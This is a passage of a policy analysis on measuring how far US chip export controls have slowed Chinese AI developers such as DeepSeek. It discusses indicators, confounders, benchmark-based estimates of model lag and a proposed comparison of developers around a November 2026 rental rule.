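The demand would also have to reach someone who could act on it. Liang could stop a DeepSeek run himself, but he would hardly do so at a foreign government's request without asking Beijing first. A public ultimatum would reach Xi but make it humiliating for him to give in. A private message from another head of state would avoid the humiliation and bypass the officials in between. Xi would still depend on his own experts to tell him how much China would lose by halting and whether the danger was real, and those experts might work for the laboratories doing the training.

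## How to measure what a control changed

Even a leader with honest advisers would have trouble finding out how much the chip controls have hindered China. The effect of a control is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the control. Outsiders can see part of what the developer did, but they have to estimate what it would have done otherwise.

The estimated effect depends on which controls the comparison removes. If only the 2023 rule had been absent, Chinese developers would have kept buying H800s. If there had been no chip controls at all, they would have bought H100s and then Blackwells, and Beijing would have had less reason to promote Huawei's chips.

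Judging an export control by a model requires knowing when the developer got its chips. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 but trained it on H800s, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out were legal until October 2023. American officials knew by December 2022 that the H800 defeated the purpose of their rule, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. V3 is therefore good evidence about the 2022 rule but poor evidence about the stricter one that followed, although many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

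### What each indicator misses

The number of chips a developer holds is the most direct indicator, but developers seldom publish it. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s in early 2025, about 30 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. The estimate relies on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek would be unlikely to confirm the H100s because nobody could legally sell them to it. Inspections can also mislead. The Information found in 2024 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, which they then showed to inspectors.

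You can't tell from the rules alone which chips developers have. Washington greatly narrowed the gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured between Nvidia's best chip and the best exportable one when it allowed sales of the H200 to China, but Beijing let in so few H200s that most Chinese developers were hardly better off.

The computing used for a training run is easier to check, at least when the developer publishes the model and the number of tokens. But a developer that loses half its chips can keep its final run the same size and cancel experiments instead, in which case this indicator shows no effect.

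Claims about wasted computing also need checking against chip utilisation. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS attributes this to the H800's limits, but V3's figures don't fit that explanation. Its H800s reached 39% utilisation, so H100s would have needed 78% to do twice as much useful work and an impossible 156% to do four times as much. If Liang's estimate is right, weaker training methods or data probably account for most of the extra computing.

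Release delays are visible only if the planned date is known, and most developers don't announce one. The time between major releases is easier to measure, though a developer can shorten it by giving a minor update a new version number. Both measures can also include delays caused by a failed experiment or a decision to improve the model.

Chip prices rise with demand as well as with restrictions. The price of renting H100s from Amazon jumped after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, although export controls had caused no shortage for Amazon's customers. The premium that Chinese buyers pay over the price abroad is a better measure of the controls' effect, because a worldwide boom raises both prices. But the premium also reflects Beijing's own import limits.

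Rationing is also ambiguous evidence of a control's effect. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users in early 2025 and blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that the company lacked computing capacity. OpenAI also limited the use of GPT-4.5 soon afterwards because it was short of chips. How long rationing lasts may be better evidence than whether it happens, since a company free to buy any chip can usually end a shortage by ordering more.

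The last indicator, a developer's lag behind the leading models, reflects the combined effect of its chips, staff, data and borrowed research. It is a good measure of the developer's overall progress but a poor guide to which of these factors is responsible.

### What else changed at the same time

Stockpiling distorts any comparison of the periods before and after a rule. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. If a developer buys early because it expects a rule, its purchases fall sharply afterwards, which exaggerates the rule's effect. Its training may show no effect until the stockpile becomes outdated.

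Better algorithms can hide the effects of a chip shortage. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to tripling computing power each year, according to CSIS. A developer that got no new chips for a year would therefore still release a much better model, and its progress would not show that the chips didn't matter.

The Chinese government was also promoting domestic chips before 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made this effort more urgent and unified, but also describes extensive national and provincial programmes. Some of the move to Huawei's Ascend would have happened without the controls. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips belongs in an estimate of everything that followed from the controls, but not in an estimate of what Washington withheld.

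Illegal supply makes the controls look weaker and Chinese industry look stronger. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 licences, reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. A model trained on those chips may seem to prove that China can manage without foreign factories, even though the chips' silicon came from one.

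Developers' own statements about a chip shortage can be unreliable because developers have reasons both to exaggerate a shortage and to deny one. A developer might deny a shortage if, for instance, it uses smuggled chips or is about to sell shares.

### How far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, made the most careful public estimate of one Chinese model's lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about 8 months behind the leading American models.

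To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the scores, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converted ability to a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro would solve half the time.

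V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was 8 months old. In DeepSeek's own published results, it performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about 2 months old.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. These tests are too easy to show much of a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers may also have trained on public test questions, deliberately or not, but they are less likely to have trained on unpublished ones.

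CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public science test. These are good reasons to prefer its estimate. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and outsiders can't repeat PortBench. CAISI also ran V4-Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s, so it measured the published model, not the service DeepSeek can offer on its own chips.

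Other estimates of lag compare different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI interprets them | V4-Pro with American models | about 2 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro with American models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | open models with closed ones | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | open models with closed ones | 4 months |
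| Epoch AI, furniture assembly test | open models with closed ones | about 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the first closed model to match it | 3.4 months |

Epoch AI (2026) measures the gap between models with downloadable weights and closed models. This isn't the same as the gap between Chinese and American models, because although the best open models are often Chinese, American companies publish weights too, and some Chinese models are closed. The gap has averaged 8 points on Epoch's capability index since January, up from about 7 in its earlier estimate. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed V4-Pro near GPT-5 when the best model it tested was GPT-5.5, so the two organisations may disagree less about the size of the gap than about how many months it represents.

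The result also depends on how lag is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time from when a closed model first reached a given score to the release of an open model that matches it. By this measure, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, although the best closed model was by then well ahead of both GLM-5.2 and the closed model it matched. The measure also leaves out how the lag grows after release. If the next open model of that quality took six months to arrive, the lag would grow from 3.4 to 9.4 months over that period and average 6.4.

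### What a tenfold shortfall is worth

Suppose a Chinese developer trains with a tenth of the leading American developer's computing power, and the leader's computing power grows fivefold a year. The time since the leader had as little as the Chinese developer has now is

12 × log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 17 months

The same shortfall equals more months when growth is slower. It equals 18 months at the 4.6-fold growth that CSIS takes from Epoch AI, and 19 months at the 4.2-fold growth that McGuire uses.

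This seems to contradict CAISI's 8 months, but the two numbers measure different things. The 17 months compare amounts of computing. A developer that trains today also has today's algorithms, which the leader didn't have 17 months ago. With computing power growing 4.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold, effective computing power grows 13.8-fold a year, and a tenfold shortfall is worth

12 × log 10 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 10.5 months

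For a 16-fold shortfall, the same formula gives a lag of 12.7 months, close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expected from America's advantage. The formula assumes that a new method reaches both countries at once. If American developers kept their best methods secret, the lag would be longer, while distillation from American models would shorten it.

Calculating the effect of the controls from the tenfold shortfall requires knowing how much computing power the developer would have had without them. None of these figures measures that effect on its own.

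| Computing power without controls, compared with the leader's | Reduction due to controls | Months lost at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| the same | tenfold | 17 |
| half | fivefold | 12 |
| a fifth | twofold | 5 |
| a tenth | none | 0 |

There is little evidence to show which row of the table is correct. CSIS argues that leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, which supports the top of the table. American cloud companies now spend seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire attributes this mainly to the lack of chips for Chinese companies to buy. But American companies also have more AI revenue and easier access to capital, so they would probably have pulled ahead to some extent without the controls.

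McGuire also reports that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If that share had held, Chinese buyers together would have received a quarter to a third as much Nvidia computing power as everyone else. Applying that ratio to the example gives a loss of roughly 7 to 9 months. The estimate is crude because it uses a national share to describe one developer and assumes that Chinese demand would have kept pace with the American boom.

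CAISI's 8-month figure needs the same correction. The controls had no effect on DeepSeek's lag if it would have been 8 months behind without them. They set it back 8 months if it would otherwise have been level with the Americans, and more if it would have led. They could even have reduced the lag if the chip shortage made DeepSeek's engineers so inventive that they got further than they would have with more chips.

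### Whether controls slowed China or spurred it on

The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China concerns chip factories. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, concludes that restrictions on manufacturing tools significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. But he finds that restrictions on chips themselves hadn't stopped Chinese developers from making highly competitive models, though they might make it harder to serve those models to many users. By his account, whether the controls worked depends on whether they were meant to hold back factories, models or services.

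The Asia Society argues that forcing Chinese companies to use worse chips or rent abroad is direct evidence that the controls work. This is good evidence that the controls impose costs, but a developer that pays twice as much for the same computing power may still train the same model if it has enough money.

By contrast, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that Americans with plenty of chips had little reason to look for, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and had encouraged Chinese competitors, though his company had a financial interest in selling chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that the controls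 limit Chinese companies' computing power but stressing that developers adapt, for instance through better memory management and training text written by models.

Brookings' argument needs evidence that developers under controls became efficient faster than others did, and DeepSeek's success alone doesn't provide it. CSIS replies that DeepSeek's gains fit the industry's existing trend, that American developers also have a strong financial reason to save computing power, and that High-Flyer cared about efficient computing before the controls existed.

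Both sides can be partly right. Suppose a control cuts a developer's computing power to a third, and the shortage leads its engineers to make training 1.5 times as efficient. The shortage has produced innovation, but the developer still has only half the effective computing power it would have had without the control. To break even, it would need a threefold efficiency gain on top of the normal trend, equal to an extra year of progress at Epoch's rate. Since DeepSeek publishes its methods, American developers can also apply them to far more chips.

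The controls may also have helped American developers directly. Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so the ones it didn't sell to China went to other customers, mostly American. Each chip that went to an American buyer instead of a Chinese one widened the gap between the two countries by two chips, and a study of China alone would miss half of that change.

### What studies of companies measure

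Most statistical studies of the controls examine companies that sell technology, not the developers that want to buy it. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading semiconductor stock index in September 2024. Schumacher read their earnings calls to decide which ones the controls had affected. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after Huawei was added to the U.S. Entity List in 2019, and again around the October 2022 rule.

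| Control | Measure | Change at affected companies | Change at unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| October 2022 rule | research spending | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher concludes that there is no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation at these companies. But the companies affected in 2022 were the ones selling chips and equipment for AI, and, as Schumacher acknowledges, that market took off within weeks of the rule. The 2022 result therefore can't mean that the controls more than doubled the growth in research spending. Without the controls, the companies' research spending might have grown even more. The sample is also small, and it excludes any company that did badly enough to leave the index before September 2024.

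Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, use a better comparison group. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on American control lists and used data on business relationships to find their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and period. When a Chinese customer went on a list, the supplier's shares returned 2.5% less than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and the suppliers hadn't found replacement customers three years later.

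The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A supplier can lose sales and staff while protecting its research budget, and Crosignani and colleagues find no significant fall in capital spending either. Their study covers many industries, not only chips, and examines controls that list particular customers, so its results are an imperfect guide to the effects of a rule that restricts AI chips for a whole country. Its most relevant finding for Chinese developers is that the listed customers formed new ties with Chinese suppliers and bought more from non-American ones. A measure of lost American sales would therefore overstate what those customers lost.

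A third estimate comes from a model and doesn't measure the effect of any actual control. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) calculates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year if all semiconductor trade with China ended. Ending all trade would be far more drastic than the present rules.

Research on innovation within China is more relevant but no more conclusive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings in restricted and unrestricted fields before and after American technology restrictions. In the restricted fields, American filings in China fell by 12% to 40%, while filings by Chinese applicants did not fall significantly. This suggests that less American knowledge reached China, although American companies may also stop filing patents in a market where they can no longer sell. The think tank CEPA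 cites a study of controls from 2007 to 2019 that found Chinese technology companies responded with more high-quality innovations. Those controls predate the ones on AI chips and restricted different goods.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying AI developers themselves. It counts how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects to work on them, before and after four American policy dates. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. The difference is one extra copy of each project about every eight weeks.

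Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese research shifted towards saving computing power after October 2022, which gives Brookings' argument some support. But ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October rule, and OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. That gave Chinese programmers a separate reason to turn to open models they could run themselves. Inferring location from time zones also weakens the study, because China shares its time zone with Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association, and more copying of projects doesn't show that anyone trained a better model.

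### Comparing developers around the November 2026 rule

The new rule on renting chips abroad makes a better test possible because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Moonshot and ByteDance apparently depend on rented chips for much of their training, while China Telecom and Huawei train on their own Ascend clusters in China. If all four slow down equally, something other than the rule is probably responsible.

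Here is how the comparison works, with invented numbers. Suppose the average time between major releases rises from 6 to 11 months among developers that rented abroad, and from 6 to 8 months among the others. The estimated effect is

(11 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 3 months

Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of causes common to both groups, such as a worldwide chip shortage. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. One can check this by repeating the calculation as if the rule had taken effect a year earlier. If the groups were already diverging then, the comparison is unreliable.

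The rule can also affect the second group, which is supposed to be unaffected. Companies that lose their rented chips will compete for Huawei's, leaving fewer for everyone else. If this caused one of the second group's two extra months, the true effect on the renters would be four months instead of three.

The rule's effects also have no clear starting date. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, and National Law Review notes that the government is accepting comments until 19 January, so the rule could still change. A few cautious data centres may have turned Chinese customers away before the rule. Researchers should probably leave out the months around the rule and compare 2025 with late 2027. Even then, one failed training run could change the result, because only about a dozen developers train large models.

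Rental contracts would provide more data. If they cluster just below the limit of 12 million TPP after November but didn't before, companies are shrinking or splitting their rentals because of the rule. The exemption for recommendation software allows another test within a single company. If ByteDance suddenly uses more foreign computing for recommendations and less for language models, either the rule is working or ByteDance is relabelling its work.

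Outsiders can't see these contracts, but they may get better data. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. BIS could also publish totals from its licence applications without naming the customers.

### Predictions to make now

Supporters and critics of the controls can explain almost any result afterwards. If a Chinese developer releases a strong model, supporters can say it would have been stronger without the controls, and critics can say the chip shortage led to a clever design. This would be harder if both sides had made dated predictions.

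For the November rule, reports and forecasts from before or just after its introduction provide useful benchmarks.

| Indicator | Expected without the rule | Expected if the rule bites | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power rented by Chinese companies | 2.8 million H100 equivalents | well below 1 million | end of 2027 |
| Successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3 | around January 2027 | after July 2027 | August 2027 |
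| Price premium for Nvidia servers in mainland China | stable or falling | rising | mid-2027 |

The first row uses the Institute for Progress's forecast, and the second uses the release gaps that a person familiar with Moonshot described to Reuters. The threshold of 1 million is a suggested standard for a clear effect, since it would mean renting had shrunk from its estimated level at the end of 2026. The price test works only if Beijing keeps its import limits unchanged.

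All three predictions depend on how many licences BIS grants. If BIS approves most applications and renting continues to grow, that would show that BIS applied the rule leniently, not that a strict rule would have failed. Forecasters should therefore make one prediction for lenient licensing and another for strict licensing.

In December 2025, McGuire predicted that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, and that Huawei would have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of that year. Checking these predictions will show whether Chinese chipmaking remains far behind, but not how much of the gap is due to the controls. McGuire also thought China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, but its later refusal of most H200s makes that less likely.

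The models' lag is a poor test of the November rule. By the Institute for Progress's figures, losing all rented chips would add less than two months to China's lag by the end of 2027. CAISI's scale is in principle precise enough to detect that, with a margin of error for V4-Pro equivalent to about half a month. But CAISI's estimate of the lag differs by six months from the one based on DeepSeek's results, and major releases are often half a year apart. CAISI would have to repeat the same tests at fixed dates on several developers' models, and even then one early or late release could hide the effect.
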